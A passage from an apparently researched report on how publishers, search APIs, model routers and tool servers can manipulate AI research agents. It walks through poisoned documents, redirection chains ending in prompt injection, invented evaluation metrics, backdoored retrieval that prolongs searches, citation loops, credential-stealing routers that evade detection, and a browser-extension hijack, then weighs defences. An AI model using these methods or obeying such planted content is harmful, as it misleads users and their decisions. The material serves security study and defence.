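Pan and colleagues extracted 30 claims from each report and calculated what share of them matched claims in the false documents. Claims that explain causes or frame the whole topic count up to twice as much as plain facts:

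contamination = total weight of the matching claims / total weight of all 30 claims

With all five documents available, contamination averaged 26.4 percent. For a question about the current state of commercial nuclear fusion, the false documents argued that magnetic fusion had failed and that sonofusion, which uses sound waves, was taking over. In this run, 77 percent of the agent's subtasks counted as poisoned, and much of its research was about sonofusion.

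Contamination could rise because later searches return more false documents or because the subtasks lead the agent to look for them. To separate these effects, Pan and colleagues took the subtask lists from runs with one false document and runs with five. They kept each list fixed and varied how many false documents later searches could return. The table shows how contaminated the reports were.

| Source of the subtask list | One false document in later searches | Five false documents in later searches |
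|---|---|---|
| Run with one false document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Run with five false documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

With the first list, five times as many false documents made no difference. Switching to the second list raised contamination by 8.7 points, even when later searches could return only one false document. Extra false documents helped the attacker only when the agent was already asking questions that matched those documents.

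The exact figures are less certain. The bottom-right cell nearly repeats the ordinary run with five documents, which gave 26.4 percent instead of 29.5, so gaps of about three points may be noise. Some of the 8.7 points could also have arisen because the subtasks stated the false conclusion and the model copied it into the report. The agent used OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may plan more carefully.

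The result should apply well to an intermediary. Pan and colleagues warn that their simulation leaves out website reputation and spam filtering, so it probably overstates what a publisher could do. A search API does its own ranking and filtering, so neither would limit it. It could also write a new document for each subtask after seeing the query, whereas the experiment used the same documents throughout.

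More rounds of research did not make the attack stronger. With three false documents, contamination stayed between 13 and 16 percent at every depth. But in the deeper runs, less of it was obvious slant and more appeared as ordinary factual claims, which a reader is less likely to question.

### Leading the agent away one query at a time

*KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a publisher attack that leads the agent through a chain of documents. The first document matches a query the agent is likely to send and directs the agent to a different search. The next ones keep it on the new path, and the last contains instructions on what to answer. In one case, an agent asked whether two plants were both orchids ended up searching for a quotation by a person who doesn't exist. Because the name is invented, only the attacker's documents match it.

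The agents gave the attacker's answer in 23 to 78 percent of cases across four models and three sets of questions that take several searches to answer. The table compares versions of the attack for two of the models on one of these sets, HotpotQA. All figures are percentages of questions.

| Version of the attack | Qwen2.5-32B: attacker's answer | Qwen2.5-32B: correct answer | QwQ-32B: attacker's answer | QwQ-32B: correct answer |
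|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 68 | – | 71 |
| Full chain | 39 | 20 | 51 | 35 |
| Everything in one document | 12 | 37 | 6 | 68 |
| Chain without the last document | 0 | 24 | 0 | 61 |

Putting the same content into one document removed most of the effect, so the sequence matters. Longer chains also tended to work better, up to a point. With QwQ, the success rate rose from 19 percent with no linking documents to 51 percent with three, then fell to 31 percent with four.

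The last row shows the effect of redirection alone. Without the final instruction, neither model gave the attacker's answer, but Qwen's accuracy still fell from 68 to 24 percent, while QwQ's fell by only 10 points. The headline success rates therefore reflect both redirection and prompt injection. The four models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models resist injection much better, as GPT-5 did in the tests by Dong and colleagues, so the full attack would probably succeed less often against them. It is less clear whether they would also resist redirection.

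An intermediary such as a search API could run this kind of attack with less preparation, because it already receives the agent's queries. Choi and colleagues assume that the attacker first learns those queries by watching the agent's visible reasoning. Without that information, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 51 to 38 percent for QwQ and stayed at 23 percent for DeepSeek-R1-32B. A search API could also leave out the instructions.

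### Changing the criteria

An attacker can change how the agent compares the options without changing the topic. In agenda seeding, which Luo and colleagues propose and test, the attacker introduces a fictitious evaluation metric without giving the agent any instructions. In the car-seat example, a page might describe a "rebound index" as an important measure of child safety. The agent looks up the rebound index of each seat, finds a score only for the attacker's, and recommends that one. The page doesn't need to criticise the other seat.

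Luo and colleagues carried out 3,520 research runs in an offline test environment. These runs produced the figure mentioned earlier, that 16 to 28 percent of reports had the attacker's target as the top pick. With the same budget, prompt injection and generative engine optimisation, which means writing pages so that AI systems will favour them, had almost no effect. This suggests that changing the question can work where arguing for an answer fails. Reminding the agent of the original question did not stop the attack, presumably because a new safety measure is relevant to a question about safety.

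A publisher could seed a metric this way, since the method requires only web content. An intermediary could do it more easily by adding the metric to one response and the scores to the next. The 16 to 28 percent figure would not apply directly to intermediaries, because they can guarantee that the agent sees both the metric and the scores.

### Making the agent look up a word

Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, apply a similar idea to advertising aimed at agents. A seller adds a true statement to a product description, such as "Does not contain blizyester". Blizyester doesn't exist, so the agent may search for it and find web pages, published by the seller, that link it to serious illness. To protect the user, the agent then marks down every product that doesn't promise to be free of it, even though the seller's listing doesn't mention any competitor.

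The researchers tested the steps separately. They gave models lists of seven beauty products, supplements, jobs or rental homes and checked whether the item with the statement reached the top two. The statement alone had little effect. When a simulated search returned a snippet about the supposed danger, Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro moved the item up in most of the four categories. For GPT-5.4 and the Grok models, the snippet often made no difference or lowered the item's position. The same snippet usually worked better when it appeared to come from the user, probably because developers train models to give search results less authority than the user's words.

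In another test, Davidson and colleagues let the models choose their own search query. Each company's stronger model was more likely to look up the invented word, and more reasoning effort generally raised the rate further. Claude models looked it up reliably in all four categories. These rates are lower bounds because each model could search only once, and some may have used that search for something else.

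This weakness is difficult to remove because a careful assistant should look up an unfamiliar chemical. The models that looked it up most often were also among the most likely to act on what they found. But Davidson and colleagues did not run the whole sequence from the agent's own query to its final ranking, so the two tests do not give an overall success rate.

The attacker here is a publisher who writes a listing and some web pages. However, the simulated search always returned the attacker's snippet, which a search API could arrange but a publisher could not guarantee. A search API could also carry out both parts of the attack alone, by putting the strange word into a snippet in one response and explaining it in the next.

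An invented term is especially useful to an append-only intermediary. When the agent asks about crash tests, the intermediary's one controlled result competes with real test scores. If the term leads the agent to ask about blizyester or the rebound index instead, no honest results compete with the controlled one.

### Prolonging the search

A service that charges per request earns more when an agent searches more. Xu and colleagues tested how much search results alone could prolong an agent's search. They used the retrieval model described earlier, in which a hidden trigger causes the model to reorder or hide genuine documents.

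They first trained a second model to recognise passages that tend to precede the end of a search. They labelled passages from the last round of a completed search as "stopping" and those from earlier rounds as "not stopping". In the strongest version of the attack, they trained the retrieval model to favour passages with low stopping scores whenever the trigger appeared. They tested it on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from TriviaQA. The quality score gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

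| Averages per question | HotpotQA, no trigger | HotpotQA, trigger | TriviaQA, no trigger | TriviaQA, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 2.2 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Final length of the agent's context, in tokens | 1,482 | 2,683 | 1,034 | 1,931 |
| Answer quality, out of 100 | 54.8 | 25.9 | 80.8 | 56.9 |

The number of searches rose by 78 and 88 percent, and the time to finish rose by 80 and 126 percent, yet the answers became much worse. The agent almost never reached its round or context limits. The longest triggered search took 33 rounds of the 100 allowed, and at most 6 in 1,000 runs exceeded the context limit.

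When Xu and colleagues limited the agent to five searches, it used them all in some runs and ended without an answer. Asked which baseball player was known as the "Georgia Peach", the agent answered Ty Cobb after two searches without the trigger, but gave up after five with it. The researchers selected this and four similar cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens. All five came from a version of the attack that hides useful documents and does not specifically aim to prolong the search.

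An attack can make agents search more even when that isn't its goal. Another version kept one genuine document, about Pavia Cathedral in Italy, at the top of nearly every list of results, whatever the question. The agents searched about one more time on average, and some of their answers seemed to come from the document. When asked about the US president's helicopter, one agent answered "Leonardo da Vinci", whom the document mentions.

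The attacker supplies the retrieval model and controls its ranking, so the result also applies to a search API, which can reorder and suppress documents too. A search API wouldn't need a trigger, because it can choose which customers and queries to target. The size of the effect is less certain, because the agent was a small model (7 billion parameters) that searched only Wikipedia. A stronger agent might detect that the results were useless and answer from memory.

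Longer searches show up in bills and logs, but they don't clearly indicate an attack. Ning and colleagues found that in fact-finding sessions, the share of repeated queries rose to 43 percent by the ninth step without any known manipulation, so an operator could easily blame a few extra searches on the agent.

### Citation loops

Zhan and colleagues tried to waste an agent's effort with fake academic papers. Their agents could search and follow references in a collection of 9,878 real papers, making at most ten tool calls per task. The proxy that handled the tools' replies added fake papers that cited one another in a loop of two, three or five. Because the attacker controls the channel, the experiment is direct evidence about an intermediary, although it tested citations instead of ordinary web pages.

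The entry rate is the share of runs in which the agent visited at least one fake paper. Waste is the share of its visits that went to fake papers when the loops had three papers. The last column repeats the rate of wrong verdicts from the separate test in which five of ten passages were false. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Entry rate | Waste | Wrong verdicts with false passages |
|---|---|---|---|
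| GPT-4o | 94.6 | 43.2 | 58.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.3 | 52.8 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.1 | 48.5 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.7 | 72.9 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.6 | 100.0 | 55.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.0 | 18.6 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.1 | 19.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 99.0 | 56.9 | 46.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 83.9 | 31.8 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.4 | 52.8 | 52.4 |

Most agents that entered these traps looked at a couple of fake papers and moved on well before using their ten calls, although Zhan and colleagues describe the traps as causing infinite loops. In runs where one of the first five models entered a trap, it made an average of 3.8 retrieval calls, 2.0 of them to fake papers. It returned to the first fake paper only about once in every two of these runs.

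Llama both retrieved a paper and followed a reference in only 8 of 450 runs, and 7 of those 8 ended up in a trap, so its low entry rate isn't a sign of resistance. Excluding Llama, the average entry rate was about 73 percent for both the older and the newer models. Average waste fell from about 54 percent for the older models to 36 percent for the newer ones, so the newer models seem to escape sooner, provided the researchers calculated waste the same way for both groups.

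Obvious fakes, papers with suspicious details and invented journals, fooled the older models in 26 percent of runs, compared with 55 percent for convincing fakes. GPT-4o still visited the obvious fakes in 52 percent of its runs.

### Why resisting false claims is not enough

An agent can reject every false claim it reads and still waste time in a loop, because a loop only requires it to follow references. A sceptical agent might even follow more of them, to check its sources. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the fewest errors with false passages of any model in the table, yet it entered 58 percent of the traps.

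Zhan and colleagues also tested this statistically by training a simple classifier to predict which false-passage attacks would succeed, then using it to predict which loops would succeed. They also did the reverse. The classifiers scored 0.55 and 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Features of the wording, such as how much a passage hedged, best predicted whether false passages worked, while the agent's habits, such as how many papers it opened, best predicted whether loops worked.

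The evidence supports testing for the two weaknesses separately, but not the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other. Among the older models other than Llama, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best and Qwen2.5 did worst on both measures. Among the newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 ranked in the top two on both. These rankings show no sign of a trade-off, though they cover too few models to establish that the two kinds of resistance are correlated.

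### Ending the search early

Ending a search early would be most useful to an attacker who can alter only one response, because the agent then never sees the unaltered results that could help it recover. An intermediary that alters every response has less need to end the search early.

Indirect evidence suggests that a result which seems to settle the question can shorten an agent's search. The false documents in Salesforce's experiment made agents search less, and the imitation registry entry in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* was meant to stop them from comparing sources. Neither study measured how often an attacker could deliberately make an agent stop.

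Xu and colleagues say their attack could make an agent stop searching inappropriately, but they report only longer searches. The weakest version of the attack comes closest to testing this because it favoured passages with relatively high stopping scores in the early rounds, but searches still became 16 to 25 percent longer. A likely reason is that an agent stops when it thinks it has an answer, and a passage that resembles the end of a search may not provide it. Their attacker could only choose among genuine documents, whereas an intermediary that writes its own results could supply a complete, plausible answer in the first response.

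Early stopping would also be harder to notice than a long search, because it costs the user nothing extra and leaves a short log with no contradictions. A short session would not look unusual either, since nearly half of the sessions that Ning and colleagues studied ended after a single query.

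## What limits an attacker's reach

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker already controlled part of what the agent read. A real attacker first has to get between an agent and its sources. They then have to recognise a query worth altering, sometimes link it to other queries from the same task, and return a plausible result in time. The agent has to read the altered result and treat it as true, and the user must not find out. How hard each step is depends largely on which service the attacker controls.

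### Getting into the path

The best measurements are of model API routers. For *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 routers through Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify storefronts, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to a blog post, *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, they registered an account on each router, ran a coding agent through it in an isolated environment, executed every tool call it returned, and observed the effects. They also planted bait, including Amazon cloud credentials and the private key to an Ethereum wallet.

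Nine of the 428 routers, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code into tool calls. Seventeen used the Amazon credentials that passed through them, and one emptied the wallet. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that the 17 routers that used the credentials were all free.

About 2 percent of the free routers inserted code, as did one of the 28 paid routers (3.6 percent). With so few paid routers, their true rate could be between about 0.1 and 18 percent, so the study can't show whether paid routers are safer than free ones.

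These were model API routers, not search APIs, and they came from informal markets where a customer may know little about the operator. The rates can't be assumed to hold for large commercial routers, and even less so for search companies. The offences were also different, since malicious code and stolen credentials can bring an attacker immediate profit, whereas a slanted car-seat recommendation needs someone who profits from it. Because the researchers monitored the tool calls that the routers returned, a router that only rewrote search results before they reached the model would probably have gone undetected.

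Customers have ordinary reasons to use such a service, and an attacker could attract traffic simply by charging low prices. Fu and colleagues list lower cost, easier key handling, and the ability to switch when one provider fails. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes a cheaper market, in which proxy servers relay developers' requests through accounts that look legitimate but may not be. Some sellers keep prices low by pooling free credits or reselling unused quotas.

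A developer may also depend on routers they have never heard of. A request can pass through several in a row, and as Help Net Security points out, the developer usually configures only the first. Any router in the chain can read the request and change the reply.

Liu and colleagues showed that an outsider can easily join such a chain without approaching any of the affected users. They deliberately leaked an OpenAI key on Chinese forums and in chat groups that share access to models, and strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens. The researchers then set up poorly protected relays on 20 domains, and other people built these into working routes. About 2 billion tokens passed through the relays. The traffic included 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of these sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval.

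Attackers can also compromise intermediaries run by honest operators. Help Net Security reports that in March 2026 attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source router, through dependency confusion, which tricks software into installing an attacker's package in place of the intended one. The code had access to every request and response on the affected systems, which would have been enough to alter search results, although the report doesn't describe anyone doing so.

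None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed, which run to September 2026, is a comparable audit of search APIs or search tool servers. It is unclear whether anyone has caught a real search API altering results for an attacker. The review excluded news reports and company blogs, where a confirmed incident would probably appear first, so the absence of a reported case in the review is weak evidence that none has happened.

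### Starting from the user's own machine

An attacker can also get between an agent and its tools by breaking into the user's computer. Preamble's *ToolJack* (2026) demonstrates this on Anthropic's Claude Desktop, which can read and control Chrome tabs through an extension. The two programs exchange messages through a relay server.

The attack begins with a program already running under the victim's user account. The program copies a session token, logs in to the relay with it, and takes the extension's place. The attacker then answers Claude's requests to list tabs and read pages. In one test, the victim had four tabs open, but Claude reported only two, both invented. Claude also summarised invented pages as though they came from the well-known sites named in their addresses.

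The researcher tried 14 versions of an injected instruction, some hidden and some disguised as routine technical text, but Claude ran none of the commands. It sometimes noticed that a passage didn't match the style of the site it supposedly came from, and sometimes checked a claim through a web search. So the attacker could change what Claude told the user, which is enough to manipulate research, but couldn't make Claude run code.

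Anthropic classed the finding as outside its threat model because an intruder with this access can already read files and record keystrokes. That objection is fair for one machine, but the relay identified users rather than devices, so a token stolen from a laptop also worked against the same person's other computers. The demonstration is good evidence that the method can work, though it covers only one product on three devices that the researcher owned and does not report how often Claude accepted false content. It also provides almost no evidence of how often anyone would use the method.

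Some products retrieve web pages on the provider's own servers, so an infected laptop or a rogue tool server can't alter a page on its way from the web to the model. OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research work this way, which is why Zhang and colleagues could not run their full attack on either without planting text on the live web. Anthropic's API does the same for customers who use its built-in search tool. The provider's search supplier can still alter a page, and malware on the laptop can still change the finished report on the screen.

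### Recognising a query worth altering

Unlike a router, a search API has to infer a task's purpose from the queries it receives. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an observer can do this. The agents in the study answered chains of questions that alternated between a company's private documents and the public web. The observer, a language model, received only the web queries from one task, in order.

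In one example, an agent searches twice for the 2020 online traffic growth of a company called Lee's Market, then finds the figure, 15 percent, in a private document. Its next question depends on that figure, so it puts "15%" into a web query. Each query looks harmless, but an observer who sees all three can infer how fast the company's traffic grew.

The table shows results for six models, in percent of tasks. The second column shows how often the agent solved the task completely, and the third shows how often the observer worked out what the agent was researching. The last two show how often the observer fully recovered a private fact, first when given a list of questions about the company and then when it had to state facts unprompted.

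| Agent's model | Task solved | Purpose inferred | Private fact, with questions | Private fact, unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 48.7 | 51.1 | 18.7 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.4 | 45.8 | 15.4 | 10.4 |
| StepFun-3.5-Flash | 51.4 | 53.8 | 17.5 | 14.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.4 | 42.2 | 21.8 | 14.6 |
| Chroma Context-1 | 15.2 | 25.3 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| Gemma4-31B-IT | 63.6 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 2.3 |

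A capable agent need not reveal much, since Gemma solved the most tasks and was among the models that leaked the least. But when Gurung and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only to solve more tasks, it sent nearly twice as many web queries, and the share of tasks in which the observer inferred its purpose rose from 51.1 to 63.5 percent.

These figures depend heavily on which model acts as the observer and which model scores its guesses. StepFun-3.5-Flash did both for the table. On 100 tasks with Qwen3-4B, it inferred the purpose 51 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.7 reached 96 percent when it did both on the same queries. Some of that gap may come from more lenient scoring, because the two models' scores for the same runs agreed only moderately. Even so, the table probably understates what a search company with a strong model could learn.

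In other ways the test favours the observer. The observer saw every query from a single task, already separated from everyone else's, and the researchers built the questions so that private details would be useful search terms. They call this setup an upper-bound-style stress test.

Most attackers also don't need to reconstruct a whole research project. If a query names a car seat and the words "crash test", an attacker who controls the search API has enough information to return a false score. Knowing the query's purpose helps the attacker decide whether the alteration is worthwhile. The same query could come from a parent, a journalist, the manufacturer or someone testing the search service for manipulation, whom the attacker most wants to avoid.

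Training an agent to protect private facts hides those facts better than it hides the agent's purpose. Gurung and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a penalty for queries that revealed private information, and the share of tasks that exposed at least part of a private fact fell from 34.0 to 6.5 percent. StepFun could still infer the purpose in 24.2 percent of tasks, and Opus could do so in 76 percent of the set of 100 tasks. Adding a program that stripped every recognised name from the queries cut StepFun's rate to 4.7 percent, but it also reduced the share of tasks the agent solved from 58.1 to 52.6 percent.

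An observer may be able to learn about the user without seeing the agent's queries. Luo and colleagues report that Jeong and colleagues inferred hidden prompts and user characteristics from the sequence of sites an agent visited and the size and timing of its network traffic. A page reader has access to much of this information in normal operation.

### What the queries hide

An attacker who controls a search API normally can't see the system prompt, the user's private files, the results from other tools or the final answer. Information the attacker can't see can spoil the attack. For example, the system prompt may tell the agent to trust only a crash-test laboratory's site, or the user may have uploaded the laboratory's report. The agent may also be sending the same query to a second search company, whose results contradict the altered ones. Without seeing the final answer, the attacker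 can't tell whether the alteration worked, which makes the attack hard to improve.

Chen and colleagues assume that their attacker has no access to the same information or to the agent's reasoning and memory. That assumption is realistic for a publisher or a search API, but not for a router.

A tool server can try to obtain more of the model's context through the tool descriptions it supplies, which the model reads when deciding what to call. *ContextLeak* (2026) describes an attack that rewrites such a description until the model both chooses the malicious tool and copies hidden parts of its context into the request. The attack fails if the model ignores the tool, or chooses it but passes on little of value. A search API behind an honest tool server can't try this because it doesn't write the description.

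### Linking queries from one task

To coordinate evidence across queries, an attacker must know which queries belong together. An attacker who controls a router can often tell from the requests, because each may contain the conversation so far. Xie and colleagues note that some routers also keep each session on the same provider account, so they group requests by session as part of normal operation.

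A search API has to group queries by task itself. Ning and colleagues did this for the DeepResearchGym logs, and their method shows what an operator could achieve with only network addresses, times and query text. They trained a classifier to judge whether two queries belonged to the same task. They then added each new query to the most similar active session from the same address, unless more than ten minutes had passed or no session was similar enough.

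The classifier was right for 94 percent of query pairs it had not seen in training, although the answers used to check it came from another language model, not from the agents' owners. If mistakes were independent, an attacker would link all the queries correctly in about 84 percent of tasks with four queries and 66 percent of tasks with eight. The multi-query sessions that the researchers analysed most closely averaged about four queries.

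Addresses alone would have been nearly useless for working out which queries belonged to the same task. Each address sent about 26,000 requests on average, so many unrelated tasks must have shared an address. The operator of a commercial search API can see which account sent each query, but a company that sells an agent to thousands of people may send all their queries from one account. The order of queries is also less informative when an agent runs several searches in parallel.

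An attacker can also manipulate results without linking the queries in a session. Many sessions have only one query, and in longer tasks the attacker could return the same false page for every query on the topic. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, a repeated page had most of the effect of coordinated pages, so being unable to link queries would weaken such an attack but not stop it.

### Replying in time with something plausible

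An attacker can't rely on waiting for a known phrase, because queries vary widely. In Ning and colleagues' logs, 38 percent of the distinct queries appeared only once, and the 100 most common made up 1.5 percent of requests. The attacker's rule has to match a topic in many wordings, and any prepared text has to fit all of them reasonably well.

Speed is probably a minor obstacle. The median time between queries was 13 to 17 seconds, depending on the type of task. This includes the agent's reading and thinking time, so it isn't a deadline for the search service, and the logs don't show how long an agent would wait before giving up. An attacker can prepare pages in advance or use a small model to produce new snippets quickly, as the honest search tool in *InfoAgent* already does for every result. The ToolJack attacker also supplied false pages while Claude was working.

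The number of results may be a bigger problem for the attacker. About 92 percent of the requests in the logs asked for exactly one, five or ten documents. If an append-only intermediary adds an eleventh result to a list of ten, even a simple program could notice. The attacker could hide the addition by dropping a genuine result, but the intermediary would then no longer be append-only. When an agent asks for a single document, any added result is conspicuous.

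### Being read and believed

An agent bypasses the search API when it fetches a page directly from the publisher. If the API has changed the crash-test score in a snippet, the laboratory's page will contradict it. Agents seldom benefit from this protection because they open few pages. It is also lost if the same company supplies both the search results and the page text, or if a hostile router handles the page on its way to the model.

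An agent is harder to mislead about subjects that its model learned about in training. If the training data included thousands of documents about aspirin, the agent will be harder to mislead about aspirin than about a car seat released last month. An attacker who can choose the topic will therefore do best with new products, small companies and recent events, which are also the subjects people most need an agent to search for.

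Some models also resist manipulation far better than others. An attacker who runs a router can see which model is in use and target the weaker ones, but one who runs a search API generally can't see this, so targeting them is difficult.

### Staying unnoticed

Two of the routers that inserted code tried to avoid detection. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other inserted code only when an agent was running without human approval on projects written in Rust or Go. A customer who tested either router with 20 ordinary requests would have seen nothing wrong. Liu and colleagues found these two because their tests happened to meet the conditions, so they may have missed routers with stricter triggers.

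A search API could choose its targets just as narrowly, and its alterations leave less evidence. Malicious code does something observable when it runs, whereas a false score in a snippet produces a normal-looking answer. Someone has to compare that answer with another source to discover the error.

Attackers differ more in what they would lose if caught than in how likely they are to be caught. An established search company could lose customers and contracts worth far more than it earns from a few slanted recommendations. If it secretly sold influence over results, it could also face claims for breach of contract or, depending on the country, action under advertising or consumer-protection law. These risks should deter the company's owners, but they do much less to deter an intruder or a dishonest employee, because the company could end up paying for the damage. Anonymous operators of free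 routers also have little to lose, because they can reopen under another name.

### How far one provider could reach

The following calculation illustrates how the conditions combine. Its success rate is that of Breadcrumbing's first method, and its other inputs are assumptions.

Suppose agents carry out one million research tasks, 5 percent of them use a hostile search API, and 1 task in 1,000 concerns the topic the attacker cares about. If the attack succeeds 56 percent of the time:

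1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.56 = 28 altered conclusions

The API handles 50,000 tasks, but only 50 are on the topic. Each of those tasks makes eight searches, and the attacker controls one result per search, so it alters 400 responses to change 28 conclusions.

Now suppose each altered response has a 0.1 percent chance of being caught. The chance that somebody catches at least one of n responses is

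1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

For 400 responses this is 33 percent, and for 5,000 it is 99.3 percent. A campaign of 5,000 responses would cover 625 tasks and alter about 350 conclusions. The 0.1 percent figure has no measurement behind it, and the result depends on it heavily:

| Chance of catching each altered response | 400 responses (28 conclusions) | 5,000 responses (350 conclusions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4% | 39% |
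| 0.1% | 33% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 98% | Nearly 100% |

The chance of discovery also depends on the number of searches per task. If an agent makes four, which is closer to the average in Ning and colleagues' logs, 50 tasks involve 200 altered responses, and the chance falls from 33 to 18 percent. The success rate might fall too, since the attacker would have fewer chances to support its claim.

### Narrow and broad campaigns

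The first calculation multiplies averages, which is accurate only if the factors are unrelated, and they may well be related. A search API that specialises in shopping could handle 5 percent of all tasks but 40 percent of those about car seats, which would raise the number of altered conclusions from 28 to 224. The figure of 28 could also be too high, because it is based on the API recognising every relevant task and on a success rate measured on SafeSearch, whose cases favour the attacker. With more resistant agents, it could fall to almost zero.

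The discovery formula assumes that each response has the same independent chance of exposing the attack. The eight responses in one task are hardly independent, because they go to the same agent and usually end up in the same log, where anyone who checks could see them all. If each task instead had a single 0.1 percent chance of exposing the attack, the risk of discovery over 50 tasks would be about 5 percent.

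Customers also differ in how carefully they check results. Suppose one customer in ten checks and catches 1 percent of the altered results, while the rest never check. The average is still 0.1 percent. If the attacker spreads 400 altered responses evenly over many customers, about 40 reach the careful ones, and the chance of discovery is again 33 percent. If all 400 go to one customer chosen at random, the chance is only about 10 percent, because nine in ten customers never check. An attacker who can tell which customers check can lower the chance further by avoiding them, and the operator of a search API can tell its customers apart by their accounts.

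The formula probably understates the attacker's risk in broad campaigns. As the same false claim or unfamiliar site appears in more customers' logs, customers have more opportunities to compare them, so the chance of catching each new response should rise. One discovery can also lead other customers to search their old logs for the same text. Varying the text for each customer makes this search harder, but the attacker then has to produce more material and risks contradicting itself.

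The assumptions therefore matter most at the two extremes. A search company that slanted its results across many popular topics would alter thousands of responses a day, so it would soon be caught even if each response had only a tiny chance of being detected. Someone who wants to influence a single decision, such as which supplier a company picks, may need to alter only eight responses. If each has a 0.1 percent chance of being detected, the attacker's overall chance of being caught is about 0.8 percent. This attacker's main difficulty is recognising the one task that matters among the 50,000, using only the queries and the account name.

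## Which defences work, and what each assumes

Any defence against a dishonest intermediary relies on something the intermediary has not corrupted, such as the model's own judgement, a cryptographic key or a second search company. The table groups the defences by what they rely on.

| What the defence relies on | Defences | How an intermediary can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can tell good content from bad | Warnings, filters, prompts to verify, provenance tagging | Plausible false text, or true text with something missing |
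| A key or connection the intermediary does not control | Signed responses, sealed routers, direct page fetching, proofs of page origin | Choosing which genuine items the agent sees |
| Another company is honest and independent | A second search provider | Both companies depend on the same upstream service |
| Most of the relevant results are honest | Methods that treat each result separately | Controlled results outnumber the honest ones that address the question |
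| A wrong conclusion cannot do much by itself | Limits on what the agent may do | A person reads the false conclusion and acts on it |

### Judging the content

The simplest defence is a sentence in the agent's prompt warning that some websites may be unreliable. Dong and colleagues tested this in SafeSearch and found it largely ineffective. They also used a separate model, GPT-4.1-mini, to remove results it classified as unreliable before they reached the agent. This roughly halved the false pages' success rate for the two agents they tested, although the filter caught only 44.2 percent of the false pages.

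The filter would probably do worse against a careful attacker. Dong and colleagues read its reasoning and found that it mostly caught pages with little to make them look trustworthy. An intermediary can also add a different false page to each of several responses. With eight responses, about 4.5 of the pages will get through on average, and if the filter's mistakes are independent, it will catch all eight only about 0.1 percent of the time. The attacker can also test pages on a similar filter first and use only the ones that pass.

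GPT-4.1-mini could often identify an unreliable page when that was its only task, but when acting as the agent it still relied on such pages, even when warned. This suggests that a separate checking step would work better than a longer prompt, though it requires extra model calls.

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* tested a cautionary prompt on ten agents. With the prompt, agents checked the invented brand that the false pages promoted in about 17 percent of runs, up from about 2 percent. A check counted only if the agent searched specifically for the brand and then opened a new page that the attacker had not written. Among runs in which the agent saw the brand, the average endorsement rate fell from about 43 to 29 percent for the crudest false pages and from about 51 to 39 percent for the best-supported ones. The benefit varied widely between models.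 On the best-supported pages, Kimi-K3's rate fell from 35.9 to 18.8 percent, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell only from 46.8 to 42.9 percent.

The prompt added an average of 1.82 tool calls per question and 24.5 percent more tokens, and made all ten agents' answers slightly less useful. According to the abstract, verification rarely led agents to drop a brand they had already accepted. But in the 23 runs where an agent with the cautionary prompt accepted the brand and then made a proper check, it dropped the brand 17 times. The sample is small, but it suggests that checking after acceptance usually worked and that agents rarely did it. An intermediary could make such checks less useful because it also answers the queries agents use to check.

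Agenda seeding uses an invented measure, like the "rebound index" in the car-seat example, to change how the agent compares products. Luo and colleagues compared four defences against it. The table pools 160 runs per condition on two models, and its first three columns of figures are percentages of runs.

| Defence | Attacker's product chosen, under attack | Best product chosen, under attack | Best product chosen, no attack | Tokens per run, no attack |
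|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 73.1 | 100 | 10,400 |
| Instruction detector | 20.0 | 73.1 | 100 | 17,600 |
| Query anchoring | 20.0 | 75.0 | 100 | 10,300 |
| Verification prompt | 8.8 | 66.2 | 86.2 | 10,700 |
| Provenance tagging | 15.0 | 78.1 | 100 | 10,500 |

The instruction detector is a model that looks for text written to command an AI system. It removed every page with a prompt injection and no harmless pages, but it missed all the agenda-seeding pages because they contained no commands. A better detector would still miss a false crash-test score, which looks the same as a true one, and a suppressed page, which leaves no text to inspect.

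Query anchoring drops follow-up queries that stray too far from the user's question. Pan and colleagues proposed it for attacks on research planning, and it halved their measure of contamination in a test on ten questions. It failed here because a query about an invented safety measure is close to a question about safety. It removed only 39.2 percent of the queries about the invented measure, along with 9.1 percent of ordinary ones. Some agents also found the attacker's pages in their first search, before any follow-up queries.

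The verification prompt had the largest effect, but partly because the agent reached fewer conclusions. It named no top product in 12.5 percent of runs without an attack and 22.5 percent of runs with one. A parent is safer with no recommendation than with a false one, but the agent also chose the best seat less often.

### Provenance tagging and its bypass

Luo and colleagues designed provenance tagging to avoid this loss. The software records how many sites have mentioned each named concept. If the agent searches for a concept that only one site has mentioned, the software labels the pages the agent first finds through that search and tells it not to treat them as decisive evidence. Pages found by searching for "rebound index" will mention the rebound index, so they can't independently show that it matters.

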